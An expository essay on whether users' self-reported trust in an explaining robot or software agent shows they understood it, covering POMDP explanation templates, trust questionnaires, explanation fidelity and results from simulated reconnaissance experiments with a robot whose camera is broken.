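# Does self-reported trust in an AI teammate show that its explanations were understood?

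## Trust, understanding and agents that plan under uncertainty

Robots and software agents that work with people usually have to act on incomplete information. Many choose their actions by solving a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential choice that specifies the agent's possible actions, their likely results and how good each result is. Because this information is explicit in the model, a program can turn some of it into sentences that explain a decision to a human teammate. Researchers in human-robot interaction have built these explanations largely to help people trust a robot when it deserves trust. To test whether the explanations work, they often ask people how much they trust the robot and how well they understand it.

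In a typical study, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) paired each participant with a simulated robot on reconnaissance missions in a foreign town. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear before going in. After every mission, participants rated statements from 1 to 7.

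A teammate might rate the robot as highly trustworthy and strongly agree with the statement "I understand the robot's decision-making process". The mission log records how often she followed the robot's advice, which provides some behaviour to compare with her reported trust. There is no comparable record for her understanding. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured understanding by self-report and could not tell whether participants understood the process as they claimed to. Without a test of understanding, the question is whether her trust can serve as evidence that she understood.

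### How the agent decides

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s) is a number for how good state s is. The agent always knows which state it is in. Its policy, π, gives an action for every state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards often count for a little less than earlier ones.

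Robots in the field rarely have that kind of certainty. The reconnaissance robot's position is known, but the robot has only sensor readings to assess whether a building holds toxic chemicals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) accounts for this uncertainty by adding a set of possible observations Ω and an observation function O, where O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The full model is the tuple ⟨S, A, P, Ω, O, R⟩.

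In place of a known state the agent has a belief, b, which assigns a probability to every state the world could be in. ("Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about a mind.) After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum uses the old belief to predict how likely each state is after the action, O weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A POMDP policy gives an action π(b) for each belief b, rather than for each state.

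As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot initially believes there is a one in three chance that gunmen are in a café. According to its observation function, its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If the camera detects nothing, "gunmen, no detection" has weight 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1 and "no gunmen, no detection" has weight 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. The robot's new belief in gunmen is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%.

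The robot's recommendation also depends on the reward. Putting the gear on and taking it off takes about a minute, while a teammate who walks unprotected into danger dies and the team has to search the town again from the start. The robot is 86% confident that the café is safe. If a restart takes ten minutes, going in unprotected loses 1.4 minutes on average, more than the gear takes, so the robot declares the café dangerous. If a restart takes five minutes, the same belief leads the robot to declare the café safe.

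Suppose the camera is broken and never detects anything, but the robot's observation function still gives it a miss rate of only 30% for gunmen. The absence of a detection now carries no information, so the true chance of gunmen is still one in three. The robot computes 14% as before because its model of the camera is wrong, even though its arithmetic is correct. Wang and colleagues gave their less able robot a fault of this general kind. Its camera failed to detect gunmen, while its other sensors and its decision-making stayed intact. Someone who understood such a robot would know not only how sure it was but also which sensor to doubt, and perhaps how it weighs a teammate's life against a minute's delay.

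### Trust, and what people do with it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It borrows a chain from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, in this account, is a behaviour, so it can differ from trust for mundane reasons. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it.

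In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote about people in organisations. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They distinguish this willingness from the judgement it rests on, perceived trustworthiness, which consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, benevolence is the other party's wish to do good to the person who trusts them, and integrity is their adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. In their model, people act on their trust only if it exceeds the risk they perceive, so two people with equal trust may behave differently.

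Robot researchers have mostly borrowed the judgement. Wang and colleagues take perceived trustworthiness as their measure of self-reported trust, and Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, call it common practice among agent researchers to adapt a questionnaire built on the three components. The fit with a POMDP is closer than one might expect. By changing the observation function, the designers of the reconnaissance robot can change its ability, and by changing the weight that the reward function puts on the teammate's health, they can change what they call its benevolence. So for at least two of the three judgements there is a fact in the model for the teammate to be right or wrong about. (Integrity has no obvious counterpart in the tuple.)

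Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whereas trust is an attitude of the user, and people often trust systems that don't merit it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of studies of user trust, points out that some authors confuse the two.

Compliance, the share of an agent's recommendations that a person follows, is not enough to show appropriate reliance, which means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If a robot assesses ten buildings and gets two wrong, a teammate who follows every recommendation has 100% compliance but has relied on it appropriately only eight times out of ten. A teammate who overrides only the two mistakes has 80% compliance and has relied appropriately all ten times. One who instead overrides two correct recommendations also has 80% compliance, but has relied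 appropriately only six times. Compliance alone can't distinguish the last two people, though one may know the robot well and the other not at all.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the agent's real capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, which they link to misuse of the machine, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which they link to disuse. Even someone whose trust is well calibrated on average, who correctly thinks that a robot is right 80% of the time, may have no idea which of its recommendations are wrong. Lee and See therefore add functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the parts and modes of a system.

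Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, give the example of a semi-autonomous vehicle trained on plenty of data from highways and little from cities. A single level of trust, even an accurate one, would serve its driver badly. The driver should trust the vehicle on the highway and watch it closely in cities, which requires knowing something about the vehicle, so good trust here depends on understanding.

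### Feeling that one understands, and understanding

Perceived understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understand the agent. Wang and colleagues call it transparency, which is confusing because "transparency" can also describe how much of its workings a system discloses. Comprehension is knowledge that a person shows by answering, predicting or diagnosing correctly. In the café, a teammate with good comprehension could say what the robot would recommend if the microphone picked up hostile voices, or could identify the camera as the broken part. Such answers draw on a mental model, the person's internal picture of how the agent works and what it will do.

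A person can understand an explanation without understanding the agent. In the reconnaissance study, one of the robot's messages ended "I am 78% confident about this assessment." Almost any adult can follow that sentence, but it gives only one number from the robot's belief and leaves out the sensor readings that produced the number, the assumed error rates and the rewards. Someone who fully understands the sentence could still be unable to find the fault in a broken robot.

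The gap widens if the explanation is inaccurate. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the decision, and a fluent explanation with low fidelity would leave a careful listener with a false mental model. Sanneman and Shah similarly distinguish how well a robot performs its task from how well it explains itself. A robot might classify objects very well but explain poorly which factors mattered or where it is likely to err. In their view, people need to judge the trustworthiness of the explanations as well as that of the robot. Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire about "the robot" which of the two a participant had in mind.

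### What the questionnaires contain

The trust items that the reconnaissance robot's teammates answered were adapted from a survey about top management. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) asked the production staff of a small plastics manufacturer to rate statements such as "Top management is very capable of performing its job." Gurney and colleagues give a version for robots, in which this statement becomes "The robot is capable of performing its tasks." Participants rate their agreement on a seven-point scale, and the researchers average the answers within each component of trust.

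Some of the original items made no sense for a robot. A robot with a fixed tendency to help can't "go out of its way" to help, so the researchers replaced that statement with "The robot understands my goals in the mission." They cut the integrity items from six to three and expanded the ability items to thirteen by adding statements about the camera, the microphone and the chemical sensor.

Those additions can give a better-informed participant a lower trust score. When the camera is broken, the right response to "The robot's camera is capable of making accurate readings" is to disagree. A participant who has noticed nothing and marks 7 for all thirteen ability items scores 7.0. Another who has correctly diagnosed the fault, and marks 1 for the two items about the camera and 7 for the rest, scores about 6.1. The lower score is appropriate for a measure of trust, but anyone who took it as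 a sign of understanding would rank the two participants the wrong way round.

Mayer and Davis also had a separate four-item scale for trust itself, which they defined as the willingness to be vulnerable. One item measures whether employees would give top management full control over their future at the firm. The robot inventory that Gurney and colleagues print has no equivalent. The trust figure in the reconnaissance study is even narrower, because Wang and colleagues used only the ability items, reasoning that their explanations targeted that component. They measured transparency with a few statements they wrote themselves, and give "I understand the robot's decision-making process" as a sample item.

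In 2018, the psychologist Robert Hoffman and his colleagues proposed scales for systems that explain themselves. According to Sanneman and Shah, the trust scale centers on two questions, which researchers can ask before and after the system gives an explanation: whether the user trusts the system's outputs and whether the user would follow its advice. On a companion satisfaction scale, people rate the explanation rather than the system, including whether it has enough detail and whether it gave them an understanding of how the system works. That last item again measures perceived understanding, so a high satisfaction score does not show that people actually understood.

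### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a questionnaire on two main counts. Reliability is consistency: do the items of a scale agree with one another, and do people give similar answers when nothing relevant has changed? The usual index of agreement between items is Cronbach's alpha. For k items of equal variance with an average correlation r̄ between them,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

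so that alpha rises with the length of the scale as well as with the correlation. The staff survey shows how much length matters. Mayer and Davis found alphas of .85 and .88 for ability in two rounds of the survey but only .59 and .60 for their four-item trust scale, and they put the low figures down mainly to the small number of items. An alpha of .60 with four items implies an average correlation of about .27. Thirteen items that correlated no better would reach .83. For stability over time they looked at employees whose circumstances had not changed, and found a correlation between successive trust scores of .75 over five months and .66 over nine.

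A scale can pass these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Someone who overestimates how well they understand a robot will probably give consistent answers, agreeing with every statement about understanding it and agreeing again after the next mission.

Construct validity is the extent to which a scale measures the quantity in its name. Researchers support it indirectly, by showing that scores correlate with other measures of the same thing and differ from measures of something else. Mayer and Davis tested whether trust could be distinguished from three aspects of trustworthiness (ability, benevolence and integrity). A statistical model with four separate factors fitted the answers better than a model with one general factor, with comparative fit indices of .96 and .94 against .88 and .89, where 1 is the best possible. A new appraisal system at the factory also raised trust significantly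 without significantly raising any of the other three scores, which would be strange if all four scales measured the same attitude.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to robots, because the evidence concerns employees and their managers. Gurney and colleagues concede that moving the questionnaire to a new domain undermines it and that it needs to be validated again, especially since they shortened the integrity scale. The natural way to check the statement about understanding the robot's decision-making would be to compare people's ratings with their scores on questions that have right answers. Wang and colleagues left such a test of participants' knowledge to future work.

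### Three readings of the question

Someone who treats trust as a measure of understanding could mean that the two are the same, that people who trust more also tend to understand more, or that a good explanation raises both. These claims need different evidence, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

Trust and understanding are different by definition. Mayer and colleagues describe a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees won't risk delivering bad news to this person because they can predict the response so well. A robot whose reward function gave no weight to its teammate's health could be just as easy to understand and just as little trusted. People can also trust a machine without fully understanding it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely, in which case trust partly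 substitutes for understanding.

Theory does connect trust and understanding, but loosely. Lee and See expect operators to trust automation more if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of doing the job. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) discuss accounts in which trust develops in stages, beginning with an accurate mental model that lets the operator predict the system. In these accounts, the system must also perform its tasks correctly for trust to develop further.

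If trust predicts understanding, then among teammates who work with the same robot and receive the same explanations, those who trust it more should also know more about it. To test this, researchers need a trust score and a comprehension score for each person. A correlation between trust and perceived understanding, such as the strong one Wang and colleagues found, is not enough, because both numbers are self-reports from the same survey and a generally favourable impression of the robot could raise both. The sign of the true relation may also depend on the robot, since understanding a reliable robot gives people good reason to trust it, while understanding the one with the broken camera gives them good reason to trust it less.

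The remaining claim is that a rise in average trust is a sign that an explanation was understood, because a good explanation improves comprehension and raises trust. Visser and colleagues, following earlier authors, use the term "explainability-trust hypothesis" for a similar, widespread assumption that explaining a system increases trust in it. In 2023 they described the evidence for that assumption as mixed and inconclusive. One possible reason is that a good explanation can expose a fault the user would otherwise have missed, so when an agent is faulty, a fall in trust may be the better sign that people understood.

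Even when average trust and average understanding rise together, it may be impossible to infer a particular teammate's understanding from their trust. Suppose that without explanations, people rate their trust at 4 on average and answer 40% of the questions about the robot correctly, and that with explanations, they average 5.5 and 70%. Within each group, trust and test scores could be unrelated, so that the most trusting person who received explanations is no more likely than the most sceptical one to know about the camera. Pooling the two groups would still produce a positive correlation, because the group that received explanations has higher averages on both measures. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that more trusting individuals understand the robot better.

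## How explanations are generated from an agent's decision model

A decision model usually contains far too much to present in full. One that recommends university courses has 117.4 million states, but a student who asks why it chose two particular courses wants only a sentence or two. Any program that generates explanations therefore selects a small part of the model, which limits what a teammate can learn from the explanation, however carefully she reads it.

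### Explaining decisions when the state is known

In an MDP, the agent's state is fully observable, so an explanation needs to show why one action is better than the others in that state. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) worked on an assistant that trains power-plant operators to handle emergencies. They noticed that every explanation a domain expert had written for the assistant started from the single variable that mattered most in the situation, so they set out to find that variable automatically.

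One of their rules measures how much the expected total reward, V, depends on each variable. A companion paper, *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, gives it roughly as

relevance of X in state s = max V(s′) − min V(s′)

where s′ ranges over the states that match s in everything except possibly X. Another rule counts how many of these changes to X would alter the best action. On a sample of 30 plant states the rules mostly picked the variable that the expert picked. In the companion paper, the researchers used the count to break ties and matched the expert in all ten cases they tried.

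The trainee sees the recommended action, a diagram of the plant with the relevant variable highlighted, and a short text. In one of the expert's own examples, the operator should close the feed-water valve, mainly because the plant is not generating power. In the automatic version, the MDP supplies the state, the action and the variable, but the text about why they matter comes from a separate knowledge base of facts about valves, steam and water. A trainee can learn a good deal about the plant from this explanation but very little about how the assistant compared its options. The highlighted variable may not even have determined the recommendation. For instance, expected reward could depend heavily on steam flow although the same action is best at any flow. Agreement with the expert is evidence that the method finds what an expert would mention, which may differ from what determined the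 recommendation.

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, start from the futures that an action leads to. Their basic quantity is the occupancy frequency λ(s), the number of times the agent can expect to be in state s if it takes the recommended action and then follows its policy. (Later visits may count for less.) Multiplying each frequency by the reward in that state and adding up gives the value of the policy:

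V = Σₛ λ(s) R(s)

States with the same reward can share a term, so the course adviser's 117.4 million states reduce to at most four terms. A template turns each term into a sentence. In one example, the recommended pair of courses is likely to take the student to six completed courses in the final academic term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action".

The program prints one sentence for each term in the explanation. It adds terms, largest contribution first, until the recommended action would be worth more than any alternative even if all the omitted terms earned the lowest possible reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recommended courses are worth 104, of which 86 comes from finishing on time and 18 from covering enough subject areas, and that the lowest reward is zero. If the best alternative is worth 70, finishing on time is enough to justify the recommendation,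 so the student gets one sentence. If the best alternative is worth 95, she gets two. Khan and colleagues generated explanations for 182 states of the course adviser, and 134 of them needed only one term. For a system that guides people with dementia through handwashing, no explanation needed more than six of the 19 possible terms.

Khan and colleagues call such an explanation sufficient because its terms prove that the action is the best one. But the proof also depends on the rewards and the values of the alternatives, and the student sees neither. The program prints "as high as any other action" whenever the recommended action has the highest frequency but falls short of a set margin (by default, twice the runner-up), so she can't tell a tie from a modest lead. Students who tried the system kept asking why it had not recommended the courses they preferred. Khan and colleagues then extended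 it to fill in the same sentences for the student's own choice, which at least gives her two numbers to compare.

*A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes* (Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, 2011) also uses course advice as its example, but its program doesn't show students probabilities, on the grounds that people reason badly with them. The program looks two steps ahead. For each course the student might take second, it compares the value of taking the recommended course first with the value of taking each alternative first. It then counts how many alternatives would be better preparation and builds the explanation from the later courses with the lowest counts.

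In one example, the program recommends a course in program design. No alternative would prepare the student better for software engineering or discrete mathematics, so the program writes that the course "will best prepare you for" those two. One alternative would prepare the student better for the algorithms course, so the program writes only that program design will also prepare the student for it. The planner looks ten steps ahead, but all of these reasons come from the next step.

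Dodson and colleagues describe their output as an argument rather than an explanation, because its purpose is to convince a student who may doubt the recommendation. The program is meant to choose the most convincing of the true statements available. They also set aside the question of whether the underlying model is correct, which they consider irrelevant to testing a method of generating text. That is a sensible division of the engineering work, but it makes a student's trust hard to interpret. If her trust rises after she reads such a text, it could be because the statements were chosen to persuade her, whether or not she has learned how the planner decides.

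### Six templates for a POMDP

An agent that plans with a POMDP is uncertain about its state, so it also has to explain what it observed, how reliable it takes its sensors to be and what it concluded. Khan and colleagues left this case to future work. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote a sentence template for each part of the reconnaissance robot's model. The robot runs on PsychSim, a simulation framework that represents the agent's expected reward calculation as a branching tree, so a program can look up the current values during a mission and insert them into the templates.

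With the action template, the robot tells its teammate its decision but not the reasons for it, as in "I think the doctor's office is safe." The teammate finds out whether the robot was right once she enters the building, so over several buildings she can judge how often it is right.

The belief template adds a probability, as in "I am 67% confident about this assessment." The robot's teammate can then see how close the decision was. If she keeps count, she can also check whether the robot is right about two times in three when it reports 67%. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) used an earlier version of the template, which gave the probability that dangerous chemicals were present. That wording is more informative because a teammate who knows the threat is chemical knows what kind of protection she needs.

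For the outcome template, the robot combines its belief with the transition function to get the chance that the teammate's health will fall if she goes in unprotected:

Σₛ b(s) · Pr(health falls | s, no protection)

The example sentence gives a 33% probability of injury in the doctor's office. In this scenario, danger always kills an unprotected teammate, so the figure is just the 67% confidence subtracted from 100%. The injury figure may be easier for the teammate to act on because it describes what could happen to her. It would add information only if some dangers were survivable.

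The robot can also report what it observed: "My NBC [nuclear, biological and chemical] sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." This connects the decision to a particular sensor. A teammate who hears several such reports and then sees what is in each building can start to learn which sensors to trust. The observation template leaves out how often each sensor errs and how much weight the robot gave to its reading.

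The sensor-model template states error rates, as in "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." The program calculates this rate from the observation function O, as the probability of any observation other than "gunmen" when gunmen are present. The rate is therefore the robot's assumption about its camera, and it would be wrong if the robot over- or underestimated the camera's accuracy.

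The remaining template covers reward. The robot computes separate expected rewards for keeping its teammate alive and for finishing quickly, and picks a sentence for each according to whether the result is positive or negative. It might warn that a house is dangerous to enter without gear, then add, "The protective gear will slow you down a little." Wang and colleagues intend this template to reveal the robot's benevolence, or lack of it. But because the wording depends only on the sign of each reward, the sentences would stay the same if the designers halved the weight on the teammate's health and the robot still recommended the same action. The teammate learns that the robot considers both her safety and the time, but not how much delay it would accept to reduce the risk to her life.

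Wang and colleagues' experiment compared a robot that gave only its decision with robots that also gave sensor readings or a confidence level. None of the robots used the outcome or sensor-model templates.

### When two sensors disagree

The difference between a confidence level and a sensor reading is clearest when sensors conflict. Suppose that the prior probability of danger in a café is 0.5, and that the danger would be armed gunmen. The robot believes that its camera detects gunmen 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. It believes that its microphone picks up hostile talk 80% of the time when there are gunmen and 10% of the time when there are none. The camera reports nothing, and the microphone reports hostile talk. (The numbers are invented, and the two sensors err independently.)

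| | If there is danger | If there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the camera reports nothing | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the microphone reports hostility | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.040 | 0.0475 |

The robot's belief that the café is dangerous is 0.040/(0.040 + 0.0475), or about 0.46. For simplicity, the robot in this example picks the more likely state instead of weighing rewards, so it declares the café safe and gives its confidence as 54%.

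Now suppose the camera has stopped working, so both entries in the camera row should be 1. The products become 0.40 and 0.05, so the correct belief in danger is about 0.89, but the robot still computes 0.46.

A teammate who hears "54% confident" can infer that the decision was nearly even. If she is cautious, she puts on the gear, which is the right choice. But she can't infer that the sensors disagreed, because a robot with no sensors and a prior of 46% for danger would produce the same sentence. When she walks in and finds gunmen, she has little reason to suspect a fault, since the robot had put the chance of danger at 46%.

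Wang and colleagues suggest that a teammate might ignore the robot whenever its confidence is below, for example, 75%. The rule works well for their faulty robot, which tended to be less confident when it was wrong, because its broken camera contradicted its other sensors. Someone could follow the rule successfully for a whole mission without knowing that the robot has a camera.

A teammate might instead hear that the camera found no gunmen and that the microphone picked up a hostile conversation. She can't reconstruct the 46% because she doesn't have the error rates. But if she already knows that the camera is dead, she can disregard it, rely on the microphone and conclude that the café is probably dangerous. She would then have a better estimate than the robot.

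She can also discover the fault herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the camera is dead and knows that a working one misses gunmen 10% of the time. She enters the café and finds gunmen that the camera missed. A dead camera would certainly have missed them, so the chance that it is dead rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%. If the same thing happens in another building, the chance rises to about 92%. Two incidents are therefore enough for a fairly confident diagnosis, provided that she remembers what the camera reported and knows roughly how often a working camera fails, a rate the sensor-model template could supply.

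Neither type of message helps when the gunmen are quiet. If the microphone also reports nothing, the robot's belief in danger falls to about 2%, so it declares the café safe with 98% confidence. With a dead camera, the correct probability of danger is 18%. Because the robot's confidence is high and its sensors agree, only a teammate who has already worked out that the camera is dead has a reason to doubt it.

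### Answering "why not my way?"

The six templates only convey information from the robot to its teammate. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) let the user propose an alternative. In their simulation, a robot with a limited battery searches a grid for a missing person and earns a small reward for visiting a location of interest. After watching the robot's route, the user draws the route she would have expected, and a program compares the two.

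The comparison uses feature expectations, which are closely related to Khan and colleagues' occupancy frequencies. For each outcome that matters, such as finding the target, the program calculates how often a policy is expected to achieve it. The calculation averages over every possible target location and gives later successes less weight. In one case, the robot's policy scores 0.731 for finding the target and 0.036 for visiting the location of interest, while the user's route scores 0.296 and 0.684. Finding the target is worth 500 and the visit is worth 3, so the robot's policy totals about 366 and the user's route about 150.

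This case is hard to explain because the target happened to lie where the user's route led, so in the run she watched, her route would have earned more than the robot's (334 against 270). An explanation has to persuade her that the robot chose well given what it knew, even though she can now see a better route. Kraske and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that, over all possible locations, the robot's policy finds the target "about twice as often as the user policy" (nearly two and a half times, by their own figures). They leave automatically turning the numbers into sentences for later work and report no test with users.

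A user who follows this explanation learns about the robot's prospects from the frequencies and about its priorities from which goal has the higher weight. The method's main weakness is that it treats her proposed route as a fixed list of moves, whereas she would presumably change course if she saw the missing person. Some of the robot's advantage may come from leaving out that flexibility, and Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming.

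### Explaining a learned policy

Many agents learn their policy by trial and error and store it in a neural network. An observer can see which action the network produces in each state, but there may be no transition function or table of rewards to translate into sentences. Hayes and Shah (2017) observe in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* that even people who can read a robot's control code may not get any useful insight into its behaviour from it.

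Hayes and Shah's system describes a policy and answers questions about it. A teammate might ask a general question, such as when the reconnaissance robot declares buildings dangerous, or a targeted one, such as what it would do if only the microphone detected a threat. Hayes and Shah applied the system to controllers built from hand-written rules and from two kinds of reinforcement learning, one of which used neural networks. An answer about a policy covers many situations, so it is more useful for prediction than a comment on a single building, but the teammate has to know what to ask. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a way to summarise a whole policy without needing a question, by grouping similar states and showing how the agent moves between the groups.

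A decision tree is another way to make a learned policy readable. It is a series of tests on the state, such as "has the agent explored this room?", in which each answer leads to another test or to an action. To explain one decision, a program lists the tests between the top of the tree and the chosen action. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, record what the agent does in many states and fit a tree that imitates it. They also train the tree on states that it reaches when it acts itself, so that small errors don't accumulate. They then give a large language model the list of tests, a description of the task and some examples, and the model writes the explanation.

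The main test case is a simulated search-and-rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The engineer either clears rubble as soon as it finds any or explores every room first, and the medic has matching strategies for treating victims. In some states both strategies lead to the same move, so the move alone doesn't reveal the strategy. The tree can distinguish the engineer's strategies because its tests are mostly about which rooms remain unexplored when the engineer explores first, and about rubble when it clears rubble immediately.

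The list of tests covers only the current decision, which limits what anyone can predict from it. Zhang and colleagues asked the language model to predict an agent's next action from the explanation it had just written. For agents that clear rubble or treat victims immediately, the model's predictions were right only 40% of the time when the current move would complete a goal. The tests that produced the current move rarely contained enough information about what came afterwards.

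### Fidelity

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the process behind a decision. An explanation with high fidelity can still be wrong about the world. The numbers in the POMDP templates have high fidelity because they come straight from the robot's model. When the robot with the dead camera reports that it misses gunmen 10% of the time, the figure is wrong for the camera, but it is the one the robot used. An alert teammate can benefit from this by comparing the reported 10% with the misses she has seen.

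Explanations based on an imitation carry a different risk, because a tree can reproduce an agent's actions while selecting them by different criteria. Suppose that during training every unexplored room contains rubble and no explored room does. The network may have learned to head for unexplored rooms, while the tree tests for rubble. The two agree in every training state, so comparing their actions in those states would not reveal the difference. A teammate who understood the tree perfectly would then predict that the engineer will pass by an unexplored room with no rubble, but the engineer would enter it.

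A language model that writes the explanations can introduce its own errors. Zhang and colleagues could check for these because they had programmed the agents' strategies. For each strategy they examined 20 states in which the current move fitted both strategies, ten with the engineer and ten with the medic. When the agents were exploring first, explanations written from the tree identified the strategy 90% of the time but the immediate goal only 35% of the time. Without the tree, the language model never identified the exploring strategy, even when it had samples of the agent's past behaviour. It tended to describe the agents as clearing rubble and treating victims immediately, which is believable for a rescue team. Readers may not notice such mistakes. In a related study, the false statements that participants marked had no significant relation to the ones that were actually there.

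Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even the tree does not guarantee that an explanation matches the agent's real decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and compare it to the rough ideas people have about what their pets are thinking. This is reasonable for predicting the engineer's next move in familiar conditions, but much less so for finding a fault. A plausible explanation that names the wrong cause could lead someone to replace a working microphone and leave the dead camera in place.

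## The simulated reconnaissance experiments with explaining robots

Researchers can check an explanation's fidelity without participants, but they need an experiment to find out how a teammate interprets it. The group behind the reconnaissance robot ran a series of such experiments between 2016 and 2022. The task changed little, which makes it possible to compare participants' ratings, decisions and, in one study, knowledge of the robot.

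### The testbed

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues designed the task, which participants do in a web browser, to make the human the robot's teammate rather than its remote operator (*Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction*, 2015). So the robot scans each building without instructions, and the human has the separate job of searching it afterwards.

The researchers also chose not to mark buildings red or green on a map or show the raw sensor readings, because the robot would then have had little left to explain. Participants learned about the robot mainly from its messages and from what they found when they entered a building.

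Earlier research had found that people follow even an incompetent robot when little is at stake, so compliance in a harmless game would be a poor measure of trust. The 2016 experiment therefore gave the robot's mistakes serious consequences. If a teammate meets danger without protective gear, she dies and the team has to start again. The gear protects her completely, but using it takes about a minute.

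Each participant kept the same robot for three missions of eight buildings each, making 24 decisions in total. One version of the robot was right about every building. The other, which had the broken camera, wrongly declared four of the 24 buildings safe (16.7%) and never raised a false alarm. The researchers scripted the sensor readings, so everyone with the same version received the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations.

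The robot also gave one of four kinds of message. All four declared each building safe or dangerous. The first added nothing else, the second added the robot's confidence, the third added readings from the chemical sensor and camera, and the fourth added readings from the chemical sensor, camera and microphone. Two levels of ability and four kinds of message made eight different robots, and each participant worked with only one.

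The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and earned $10 for a session of about 90 minutes. Hardly any had experience with reconnaissance or working with a robot. The researchers averaged each person's ratings from the three missions.

### Results with the broken camera

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment in two rounds. In the first, they compared the robot that gave no explanation with the one that reported readings from two sensors. The readings raised perceived understanding but had no significant effect on trust or performance. The researchers concluded that the readings did not help people decide what to do. If a teammate distrusts the camera, she learns nothing when it reports no gunmen, and the chemical sensor can't detect gunmen, so her only safe choice is to wear the gear. For the second round, the researchers added two messages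 that might be more useful, one that included the microphone reading and one that included the robot's confidence.

Wang and colleagues published the results in two papers in 2016. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* leaves out the two-sensor robots and analyses 140 people, while *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* includes them and analyses 202. Where the papers cover the same groups, the averages match almost to the last digit. The papers largely report the same data, so neither replicates the other.

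These are the averages for participants whose robot had the broken camera:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Perceived understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Successful missions | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |

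The three-sensor and confidence groups both did significantly better than the other two groups on trust, perceived understanding, mission success and correct decisions. Compliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

Although compliance changed little, people became much better at choosing which recommendations to follow. A participant's correct decisions consist of the right recommendations she followed and the wrong ones she overrode. It follows that

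wrong recommendations followed = (compliance − correct decisions + error rate) / 2

where each quantity is a percentage of all decisions. For the group without explanations, this comes to (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7)/2 = 9.5% of decisions, or about 57% of the robot's mistakes. The same group rejected about 22% of the robot's correct recommendations. They would have done better to obey it blindly, since that would have made them right 83% of the time. Participants who heard the robot's confidence followed only about 28% of its mistakes and rejected about 4% of its correct recommendations. (The calculation assumes that the error rate was 16.7% in every group.)

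So the explanations clearly improved appropriate reliance, though a teammate can act on a low confidence level without learning how the robot works.

### Results with the reliable robot

When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. Average trust was 6.39 without an explanation, 6.57 with the three-sensor explanation and 6.18 with the confidence explanation. Perceived understanding was 5.82, 6.27 and 5.53, respectively. The ratings were already close to the top of the scale, and with around 20 to 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that these participants had no reason to study the messages because the robot never made a mistake.

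Even so, participants didn't always follow the reliable robot. Compliance ranged from 88% to 93%, and participants were wrong every time they departed from its advice.

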